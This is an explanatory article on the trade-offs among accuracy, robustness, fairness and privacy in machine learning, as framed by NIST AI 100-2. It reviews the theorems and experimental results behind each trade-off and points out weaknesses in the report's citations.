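# Trade-offs among accuracy, robustness, fairness and privacy in trustworthy AI: the open challenge in NIST AI 100-2

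## What the two NIST editions say about the trade-offs

People expect an AI system to give correct answers, keep giving them when someone tampers with its inputs, treat different groups of people alike, and not leak the personal records it was trained on. Researchers call these attributes accuracy, robustness, fairness and privacy. Improving one can make another worse, and how much of this trade-off is unavoidable is an open research problem.

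The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists these trade-offs as an open challenge in NIST AI 100-2, its report on attacks against machine-learning systems and defences against them. NIST approved the 2023 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), on 2 January 2024. Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University wrote it with Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the company Robust Intelligence. The March 2025 revision (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) kept the title and added two new authors from the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security.

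The guidance is voluntary, and according to a footnote in both editions, it sets no legal standard and has no force of law. It is based on a literature review, conversations with experts and the authors' own research. The passage on trade-offs contains no data of its own, so its claims can be no stronger than the papers it cites.

No later edition seems to exist. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, slides for a spring 2025 forum, Vassilev (2025) described the report as "maintained annually" but labelled the next edition only "e202X". In early December 2026, NIST's web page for the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues still listed no successor, though it noted an error to be corrected in a future revision.

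### What the attributes mean and how researchers measure them

NIST's general framework for AI risk lists seven attributes of trustworthiness, which Vassilev reproduces in his slides: safety, privacy, fairness (including the reduction of harmful bias), validity and reliability, security and resilience, transparency and accountability, and lastly interpretability and explainability. The list does not name accuracy or robustness. The glossary of the 2025 edition also has no entry for accuracy, robustness, fairness or privacy. This gap matters because testing whether two attributes conflict requires first choosing a measure for each. The usual measures come from the research literature.

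Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly. It is an average, so a model can score very well and still fail on the inputs an attacker chooses. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model misclassify it, such as a doctored stop sign that a vision system mistakes for a speed limit sign. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit, such as a maximum change to any pixel.

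Researchers mostly measure robust accuracy by attacking a model and counting how often it is still correct. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower the figure. Vassilev and colleagues cite two cases that show how badly such measurements have misled people. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

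Adversarial training is among the few defences that have held up. The trainer makes adversarial examples against the model while it is still learning, and trains it on those examples with their correct labels. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖z‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + z, y) ]

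θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, z for the attacker's alteration and r for the limit on the size of z. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each batch of data, the trainer first holds θ fixed and looks for the z that raises the loss most, usually by taking several small steps that increase the loss and bringing z back within the limit whenever its size exceeds r. The trainer then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

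Each uphill step in this procedure needs another pass through the network, so an inner search of ten steps makes training take roughly ten times as much computation. The formula also has no separate term for the unaltered input x, so training reduces the loss at the worst point near x even if the answer at x itself gets worse. Vassilev and colleagues write in section 2.2.5 that adversarial training is computationally demanding and that its benefits usually come with lower accuracy on clean data.

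The NIST editions name two other defences that have proved resilient. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. Formal verification uses software to try to prove that no alteration within a set limit can change the answer. Both methods can guarantee a minimum level of robustness, whereas testing with an attack gives only an upper bound. However, smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs, and verification scales poorly to large networks.

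Group fairness requires a model's error rates or decisions to be similar across groups of people. One measure compares the share of each group that gets a favourable decision, such as a loan. Another compares how often the model rejects people in each group who would have repaid. A model can satisfy one measure and fail the other. For example, if repayment rates differ between the groups, a model that approves exactly the people who would repay makes no errors but approves a larger share of one group. Class disparity is the difference in a model's accuracy between categories of input, such as cats and trucks. It is related to group fairness but need not involve groups of people.

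For privacy the standard definition is differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes what a training procedure is likely to produce. Take a randomized training procedure M, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. When δ is zero, one person's record can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely with ε = 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely with ε = 1. The original definition has no δ. Vassilev and colleagues interpret δ as the probability that information leaks by accident, and in practice people keep it very small.

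DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), is the most widely used way to train a model under this guarantee. Ordinary training computes a gradient for a batch of examples, that is, the direction in which to move the parameters so as to reduce the loss. DP-SGD changes this in two steps:

1. Clipping. The trainer computes a separate gradient g for each example and shrinks it if it is longer than a set length C, by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C). No single example can then push the model further than C.
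2. Noise. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and only then averages and updates the model.

The final ε comes from tracking the privacy loss over all the updates. Accuracy falls because clipping distorts what the model learns from unusual examples and noise makes the rest less precise.

Privacy can also be tested directly with membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example when the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease. In a simple version by Yeom and colleagues, the attacker guesses "member" if the model's loss on the record falls below a threshold, because models fit their training examples better than other data. Differential privacy limits the success of any such attack. With δ at zero, an attacker who starts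 from even odds can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, or 73 per cent for ε = 1. The attack therefore gives a lower bound on the true leakage and the guarantee gives an upper bound, so resistance to a weak attack is little evidence of privacy.

Section 2.4.5 of NIST AI 100-2 describes choosing ε as one of the main practical difficulties. The analysis of methods such as DP-SGD often assumes the worst case and overstates the leakage, so a developer who sets ε from theory alone loses more accuracy than necessary. Developers therefore often accept large values of ε. The release of the 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, which allows a factor of more than 300 million in the formula above. Taken literally, that guarantees almost no privacy, though the actual leakage may be far smaller. NIST AI 100-2 recommends that developers also audit their models by attacking them, for instance by planting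 artificial records in the training data and checking whether the model reveals them. It adds that differential privacy offers no guarantee against an attacker who wants to copy the model itself.

### From "is not possible" to "may not be possible"

The 2023 edition states in section 4.5 that it "is not possible" to maximize performance on all the attributes at once. In section 4.1.1 of the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues write that it "may not be possible". The advice to organizations also softened, from saying they "will need to" accept trade-offs to saying they "may need to".

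The earlier sentence is a claim about every AI system, so a single counterexample would refute it. For example, if the categories in some task lie so far apart that no permitted alteration can move an input from one to another, nothing in principle stops a model from having both perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy. The later sentence leaves the question to be settled by evidence in each case. It is also more consistent with the new passage on multi-objective optimization, which says that a use case might have a single optimum.

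The newer edition gives no reason for the change in section 4.1.1, and it does not soften every claim. Section 2.2.5 still attributes "inherent trade-offs between robustness and accuracy" to all three of the resilient defences. That claim is about existing methods, though. The next sentence describes designing models that resist such attacks and keep their accuracy as an open problem, which implies that NIST does not consider such models proven impossible.

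Vassilev, the lead author, kept using the stronger word. In slides that must postdate the March edition, because they cite an April 2025 blog post, he calls simultaneous maximization "impossible" and says that organizations "need to accept trade-offs". Slides leave little room for qualifiers, so this is weak evidence that he rejects the softer text. Still, an audience in 2025 could hear a different position from him than the one in the report.

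The 2025 edition makes a weaker claim about the trade-offs than the 2023 edition but lists them earlier. In 2023, Vassilev and colleagues placed them fifth of seven topics in the closing chapter, after the scale of training data, the theoretical limits on robustness, open versus closed models, and supply chains. In 2025, they split that chapter in two and put the trade-offs first among three "key challenges", ahead of the theoretical limits and the difficulty of evaluation. They moved scale and supply chains to a general discussion.

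### The evidence NIST cites

In section 4.1.1 Vassilev and colleagues make four claims about particular attributes and cite ten works for them.

- Systems optimized for accuracy alone tend to do worse on robustness and fairness. For this they cite Tsipras and colleagues, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019); Zhang and colleagues, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019); Dutta and colleagues, *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2020); Chang and colleagues, *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020); and Rahmattalabi and colleagues, *Fair Influence Maximization* (2021).
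- Systems optimized for robustness may have lower accuracy and worse fairness. Here they cite Zhang and colleagues again, with Wang and colleagues, *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020), and Benz and colleagues, *The Triangular Trade-Off between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness* (2021).
- Privacy trades off against fairness. The only citation is Jagielski and colleagues, *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019), of which Oprea is a co-author.
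- Explainability, meaning how far people can understand why a model gave an answer, trades off against robustness. The citations are Jabbari and colleagues (2020) and Minh and colleagues (2022).

The last claim, that explainability reduces robustness, has the weakest support on the page. Neither of the two entries cited for it has a title on that subject. The paper by Jabbari and colleagues is titled *An Empirical Study of the Trade-Offs between Interpretability and Fairness*. The entry for Minh and colleagues combines details from two articles. Its journal and page numbers are those of a review of explainable AI, but its title, about balancing health data privacy and access, and one of its two identifiers belong to an article by Bak and colleagues that appears elsewhere in the same reference list.

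The entry for Benz and colleagues also has a lesser fault. It places the paper at a workshop of the 2021 CVPR computer vision conference but gives an identifier from the Association for Computing Machinery, which does not publish that conference's papers. The paper's title fits the claim. *Fair Influence Maximization* fits less well. Influence maximization is the problem of choosing whom to inform first so that a message spreads furthest through a social network, which is quite different from a classifier making more errors on one group than another.

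All ten works date from 2022 or earlier, and none has a title about a generative model such as a chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive from generative AI throughout their taxonomy, but in this section they discuss AI systems in general.

Section 4.1.1 also omits the trade-off between accuracy and privacy, perhaps the most familiar one, though it comes up several times in sections 2.3 and 2.4. In a passage on data reconstruction, NIST AI 100-2 cites Feldman's proof that a model must memorize training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. The proof bears directly on this trade-off, but the section on trade-offs doesn't mention it. That section doesn't mention a trade-off between privacy and robustness either. Elsewhere, NIST AI 100-2 describes a case where protecting privacy also helps robustness. Ma and colleagues proposed differential privacy as a defence against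 poisoning, in which an attacker plants records in the training data, because limiting the influence of every record also limits the influence of the planted ones. This defence, too, may lower accuracy.

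## What mathematical results prove about conflicts between attributes

A conflict between two attributes may be unavoidable, so that no model could do well on both, even with unlimited data and computing power. It may instead result from current methods, if a model that does well on both exists but training doesn't find it or would need more data than anyone has. Experiments can't easily distinguish these cases, because failing to train a better model doesn't prove that none exists. A theorem can distinguish them, but only for data and models that meet its assumptions.

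### Robustness and accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the conflict is unavoidable in a simple task they designed for the purpose. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature, which equals y with probability p (say 95 per cent) and −y otherwise.
- A large number d of weak features. Each is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Because η is small, a single weak feature gives almost no information about y.

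A classifier can exceed 95 per cent accuracy by ignoring the reliable feature and averaging the d weak ones. The average still has mean ηy, but its variance is only 1/d. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches y more than 99 per cent of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06. This barely affects the reliable feature, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and the averaging classifier is right less than 1 per cent of the time.

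Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier for this task faces the same problem. If its clean error rate is q, its robust accuracy is at most

q × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent clean accuracy has at most 76 per cent. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95 per cent clean accuracy and 95 per cent robust accuracy.

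The multiplier comes from inputs on which the reliable feature and the weak features indicate different classes. This happens on about 5 per cent of clean inputs, where the weak features are right, and on about 95 per cent of attacked inputs, where the reliable feature is right. A classifier can't distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones, so relying on the weak features when they disagree with the reliable one lowers its accuracy under attack by 19 times as much as it raises its accuracy on clean data.

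More data would not remove the limit, which applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Still, robustness in this task requires giving up little clean accuracy. For one kind of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues showed that ordinary training gives over 99 per cent clean accuracy and under 1 per cent robust accuracy, while training against the attacker gives 95 per cent on both.

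The proof assumes that no feature is both almost perfectly predictive and hard to alter, and that the attacker is strong enough to cover the whole distance between the two classes' average values of the weak features. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images are different. In four image datasets, they looked for the two most similar images from different classes. They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

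| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

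All the distances between images of different classes are more than twice the attack limit r. If the same holds for all possible images, a classifier can be perfect by assigning each image to the class of the nearest possible image. An attacker who changes a picture of a cat by at most r leaves it within r of a cat and more than r from any dog, so the answer stays correct. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent. The networks they trained for robustness did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap.

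However, the classifier in the proof depends on every possible image of each class, so the proof doesn't show how to learn it from a finite dataset. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distributions. This limitation is serious because random points with thousands of features are nearly always far apart. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while an attack can change each feature by at most 0.06. A dataset from that task would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier for the task can be both highly accurate and robust.

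Human vision may be better evidence that a good classifier exists, since changes this small rarely affect what people see. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use fragile features that people ignore.

Limited data is another possible cause. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about a different task with normally distributed features. One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs more, by a factor that grows like √d/log d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses the amount of training data. Limited data can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean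 accuracy when training examples were few, and began to reduce it as they added more.

Two theorems in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) help to reconcile these positions. They apply to classifiers flexible enough to draw almost any boundary between two classes. Making such a classifier robust to changes of size r moves its boundary away from the most accurate one by a distance of at most order √r, or order r if the most accurate boundary is regular enough. So the conflict weakens as the attacks get smaller. However, the bound is on distance, and even a small shift can cause many errors if many inputs lie near the boundary.

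The other theorem shows that some loss of accuracy can remain even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the network design behind chatbots that separates two overlapping normal distributions. After adversarial training, the network makes strictly more errors on clean inputs than the best possible classifier. This is compatible with the result of Morris and colleagues, because an unavoidable loss can still be small when the attacks are small.

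None of these theorems establishes whether robustness must reduce accuracy on natural images, because nobody knows their true distribution. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that recent robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models than early ones did, but still fall well short.

### Privacy and fairness

The main impossibility result concerns equal opportunity, which requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that satisfying equal opportunity exactly can be incompatible with pure differential privacy (δ = 0). A training procedure that guarantees both can be no more accurate than giving everyone the same answer.

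Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a mistake in their proof. It relied on two groups having different rates of correct approval, but both rates were in fact 100 per cent. Agarwal then proved a stronger result in three steps:

1. Suppose the procedure has some chance of producing a classifier h from one dataset. Changing one record can reduce that chance by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can't reach zero. Since a series of such changes can turn any dataset into any other, the procedure has some chance of producing h from every dataset.
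2. The procedure guarantees fairness, so h must be fair on every dataset.
3. Suppose h doesn't give everyone the same answer. Then it rejects some person in one group and accepts some person in the other. Imagine a population in which everyone in the first group has the rejected person's features and nearly all of them would repay, while everyone in the second group has the accepted person's features and few would repay. Among those who would repay, h rejects everyone in the first group and accepts everyone in the second. This contradicts step 2, so h must give everyone the same answer.

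The argument works for any finite ε, even one so large that it gives almost no privacy. It also rules out approximate fairness if the procedure must guarantee it every time, because the rates in step 3 are 0 and 100 per cent.

Cummings and colleagues proved that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability, and gave an efficient algorithm that achieves this while staying accurate. As step 1 requires, the learner can still produce very unfair classifiers, but the chance of this can be tiny and the guarantee allows for it, so step 2 no longer applies.

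Allowing δ above zero removes step 1 instead, because a very unlikely result can then become impossible when one record changes. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues designed two algorithms that combine this weaker form of privacy with equalized odds, which requires equal rates of wrongful approval as well as equal opportunity. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) notes that these algorithms are consistent with the impossibility result because they don't use pure differential privacy. NIST cites the 2018 paper for a conflict between privacy and fairness, though its main contribution is a way to combine them. Jagielski and colleagues also found trade-offs among privacy, fairness and accuracy, which were milder when the classifier could use group membership.

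Real systems rarely meet the assumptions of the impossibility theorem. DP-SGD normally uses a δ above zero, and developers check fairness on the population they serve, not on every possible population. Agarwal accepts that real data are probably better behaved than the theorem allows. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) has a similar result for choosing where to put a public facility. Every meaningfully private method places a heavy burden on some individual in at least one possible arrangement of people, but only because of arrangements the paper calls "pathological". Without them, privacy, fairness and overall welfare are compatible.

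Fairness and accuracy can also conflict when there is no privacy requirement. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for certain data distributions, any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity exactly is no more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. In these distributions, some people with identical records must have different outcomes, because otherwise a classifier could make no errors and would then satisfy equal opportunity. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) adds further limits of this kind and traces them to the task, the learning algorithm and the model's architecture.

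For ordinary datasets, the more useful question is how much unfairness privacy adds. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, proved an upper limit. For a model with m parameters and n training records, privacy changes a group's fairness score by at most

C × √m / (n × ε)

with high probability. The fairness score compares the group with the population as a whole, and C depends on the model and the data. The proof first shows that with more data, the noise needed for privacy moves the model's parameters less. It then shows that a small move changes few decisions, unless the model was close to undecided about many people. A model that is confident about a group therefore gives that group a better guarantee.

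Mangold and colleagues calculated the limit for two datasets with ε = 1. With 182,339 training records from celebA, which describes photographs of celebrities, privacy could change equal opportunity by at most 10.4 percentage points. With about 1.5 million records from folktables, which contains US census data, the limit was 0.17 points. The celebA limit is too large to be very reassuring, but the private models they tested differed from the original by less than the limits allowed.

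The theorem needs a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point and curves upward around it. Regularized logistic regression, the simple method used in these tests, meets this condition, but deep neural networks don't. The link between small parameter changes and small fairness changes would still hold for them, but nobody has a tight bound on how far private training moves their parameters. The theorem also only compares the private model with the original, so if the original is unfair, the private one may be just as unfair.

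### Privacy and accuracy

Limiting the influence of any one record costs little when many records show the same pattern, but some cases occur only once in a dataset. The proof that NIST cites on the need to memorize training labels, from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turns on such cases. Feldman measured memorization of a training example as

Pr[the model gives x the label y, if trained with (x, y)] − Pr[the same, if trained without it]

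A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it saw that example.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of different species seen from different angles. Suppose a training set of n images contains only one image from a subpopulation. Memorizing that image's label is useless if the subpopulation is so rare that it will never appear again, but helps with future images if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all images. A single example can't show which is true, so the best strategy is to memorize the label in both cases.

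This matters when the data have a long tail, meaning that rare subpopulations together make up a large share. Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error rate is about 15 per cent, and not fitting these single examples raises the error rate by about 7 percentage points.

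Strong differential privacy prevents this kind of memorization. If a model trained without a certain example would guess that example's label correctly 10 per cent of the time, adding the example to the training data under pure differential privacy with ε = 1 can raise this to at most 27 per cent. The resulting errors fall mainly on rare cases, so groups of people who are rare in the data lose more accuracy than others. A conflict between privacy and accuracy can therefore also become one between privacy and fairness.

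Feldman's theorem assumes a long tail and rare labels that the learner can't work out from other examples. The first assumption is realistic, as researchers have found long tails in many image and text datasets. Whether the second holds depends on the task and on what the model already knows. For example, a model that had learned about rare bird species from public photographs would have less need to memorize private photographs of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear how far such results carry over to typical datasets.

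A model may also have to store details irrelevant to its task. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) studied a task where each example is a string of bits. In each category, a few of the bits have fixed values and the rest are random. A learner that has seen only one example of a category can't tell which bits are fixed, so it has to compare all of them to recognize another member. Brown and colleagues proved that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of the information in its training set, most of it irrelevant. Since differential privacy limits how much a model can store about its data, a strongly private learner can't reach that accuracy. NIST cites this paper, too, outside its section on trade-offs.

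Their proof assumes that the categories are independent of one another, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect a weaker result to hold without this assumption. The theorem also doesn't prove that an attacker could extract the stored information in practice, though the researchers did recover training examples from simple neural networks.

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, showed that a learner needs to memorize less when a category has more than one example. If the categories are clusters of normally distributed points in d dimensions, a learner with k examples of a cluster must store on the order of d/k bits of irrelevant information, for k up to about √d. In the bit-string task of Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls much faster, roughly as d/4^k, so with three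 examples it is about d/64. Simple algorithms come close to both minimums.

For the normally distributed clusters, more data reduces the conflict between privacy and accuracy, but a better algorithm can do little more. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to language models, which predict the next word by placing similar contexts close together and so face many small clustering problems. This is an analogy, not part of the proof. Collecting more text may not remove the conflict, because larger datasets tend to include new cases that appear only once.

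## What experiments on trained models have measured

Most experiments on robustness use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and cars. The usual limit lets an attack change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a model's errors under attack into two kinds. Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted alteration can push them across. Therefore

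robust error = natural error + boundary error

Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each kind:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β × max over permitted x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The model's output for an input x is f(x), and x′ is an altered version of x. The first term penalizes wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The second term penalizes any difference between the model's answers to x and x′, whether or not those answers are correct. The weight β lets the trainer choose how much accuracy on unaltered inputs to give up for robustness.

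On CIFAR-10, a model trained with β = 1 had 88.64 per cent clean accuracy and 48.90 per cent robust accuracy. With β = 6, clean accuracy fell to 84.92 per cent and robust accuracy rose to 56.43 per cent. An ordinary network of the same design had 95.29 per cent clean accuracy.

As Zhang and colleagues increased β, the weight on robustness in training, each added point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of clean accuracy. In a smaller network, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

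Newer models have surpassed these 2019 figures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, which tends to give lower scores than the test Zhang and colleagues used. *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, contains an old copy of the leaderboard. The top CIFAR-10 model in that copy, from 2023, had 93.27 per cent clean accuracy and 71.07 per cent robust accuracy. Despite the harder test, its clean accuracy was 8 points higher than that of TRADES with β = 6, and its robust accuracy was 15 points higher.

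The 2023 model was both more accurate and more robust than the 2019 TRADES model. It was also larger, and its training included 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many images as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. The accuracy lost in one experiment is therefore not necessarily the smallest loss that robustness requires.

More data and larger models may not close the whole gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model size, the amount and quality of data, and computing power. Using these estimates to plan training raised the record by about 3 points, to 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack, but the estimated curves level off below 100 per cent.

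The test is part of the reason. People also misclassified many of the altered images that the best network got wrong. Small changes to an image therefore affect human vision more often than researchers had assumed, at least for images this small. If an alteration makes a cat unrecognizable to people, a model's failure to recognize it is little evidence of a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

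Later models may have passed the 2024 record, but robust models still had clearly lower clean accuracy than undefended ones in 2026. The robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* compared in July had clean accuracies of 82 to 94 per cent, against 99.44 per cent for an undefended reference model. Robust models also had substantially lower clean accuracy than undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. The exception was a CIFAR-10 test that limited the overall size of an alteration instead of the change to each pixel, where some robust models matched or beat the reference.

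Progress has been much slower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In April 2026, *Robust Alignment* used this dataset to compare a new training method with nine earlier ones, partly because the dataset may be closer to practical use. The new method had the highest average of clean and robust accuracy, so methods for reducing the trade-off are still improving.

### Uneven losses between classes

An average can hide large differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The table shows the ordinary model's two hardest and two easiest classes.

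| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

The ordinary model had no robust accuracy in any class. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy more than five times as much for cats as for cars, yet cats gained about a quarter as much robustness. Rarity can't explain this, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class.

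Xu and colleagues explain the difference with a simple task that has two equally common classes, one more spread out than the other. A model trained in the ordinary way already makes more errors on the spread-out class. Training for robustness moves the decision boundary further towards that class, so the model misclassifies more of its members and fewer members of the compact class. The gap in error rates between the classes can therefore grow even if average accuracy hardly changes.

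TRADES had a similar effect in their tests. Raising its weight from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 5 points on average and by 8 points in the worst class.

They also designed a partial remedy. During training, the method measures each class's error rate on held-out images. If a class falls too far behind, the method gives its errors more weight or trains it against larger alterations. Using both adjustments on CIFAR-10 raised the worst class's clean accuracy by 7 points and its robust accuracy by 13 points. Average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, while average robust accuracy rose by almost 4. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the remedy improved all four accuracies.

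Much of the disparity therefore came from the training method. Even after the remedy, robust accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was only 30.5 per cent, compared with an average of 47.3 per cent. Three years later, *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory, despite several more attempts to improve it.

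These results concern disparities between classes such as cats and cars, which don't themselves harm people. Xu and colleagues warn that a robust face recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less well than others, but their experiments didn't test this.

Enforcing group fairness can make a model easier to poison. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found that planted training records reduced the accuracy of simple classifiers more when the classifiers had a fairness constraint. This held on both COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and Adult, a census dataset. When the planted records amounted to a fifth of the clean COMPAS data, the constrained classifiers did little better than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

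### Robust models and membership inference

Adversarial training can also make a model leak more about its training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested how often membership inference could tell CIFAR-10 training images from other images, a task where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images | Success of membership inference |
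|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| TRADES | 87.99% | 76.06% | 46.50% | 67.08% |

The adversarially trained model resisted attacks on almost all its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. This difference helps to identify the training images. Training against larger alterations increased the success rate of membership inference from 66.54 per cent with a limit of 2/255 to 72.43 per cent with 4/255 and 75.67 per cent with 8/255.

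The TRADES model was about as robust as the adversarially trained one and slightly more accurate on clean images, yet it leaked less. Models with similar robustness can therefore differ in privacy. Leakage seems to depend more on how closely a model fits its training images than on how well it resists attacks on new ones.

Results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, support this explanation. Membership inference succeeded 57.12 per cent of the time against the ordinary model, but at most 52.67 per cent of the time against models from three training methods that give a provable minimum level of robustness. These models fitted even their training images poorly, however, and their clean accuracy was 6 to 18 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

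If overfitting causes the leakage, the millions of synthetic images used to train more recent robust models might reduce it. Song and colleagues did their experiments before those models existed, so their figures don't show how much a current robust model leaks. The synthetic images could also carry private information if the program that generates them was trained on private data.

### Private training and small groups

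Differential privacy prevents such leaks by design, but it can lower accuracy more on some classes than on others. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) kept only 500 images of the digit 8 in the MNIST training data and about 6,000 of each other digit. They trained one network normally and one with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23. Accuracy on the digit 2 was 99 per cent with normal training and 98 per cent with DP-SGD, while on the digit 8 it was 97 and 77 per cent.

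Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the digit 8 to only 93 per cent, so most of the loss came from combining them. A batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s. The network learns them slowly, so their gradients stay large and clipping shrinks those gradients the most. The noise can then drown out what remains.

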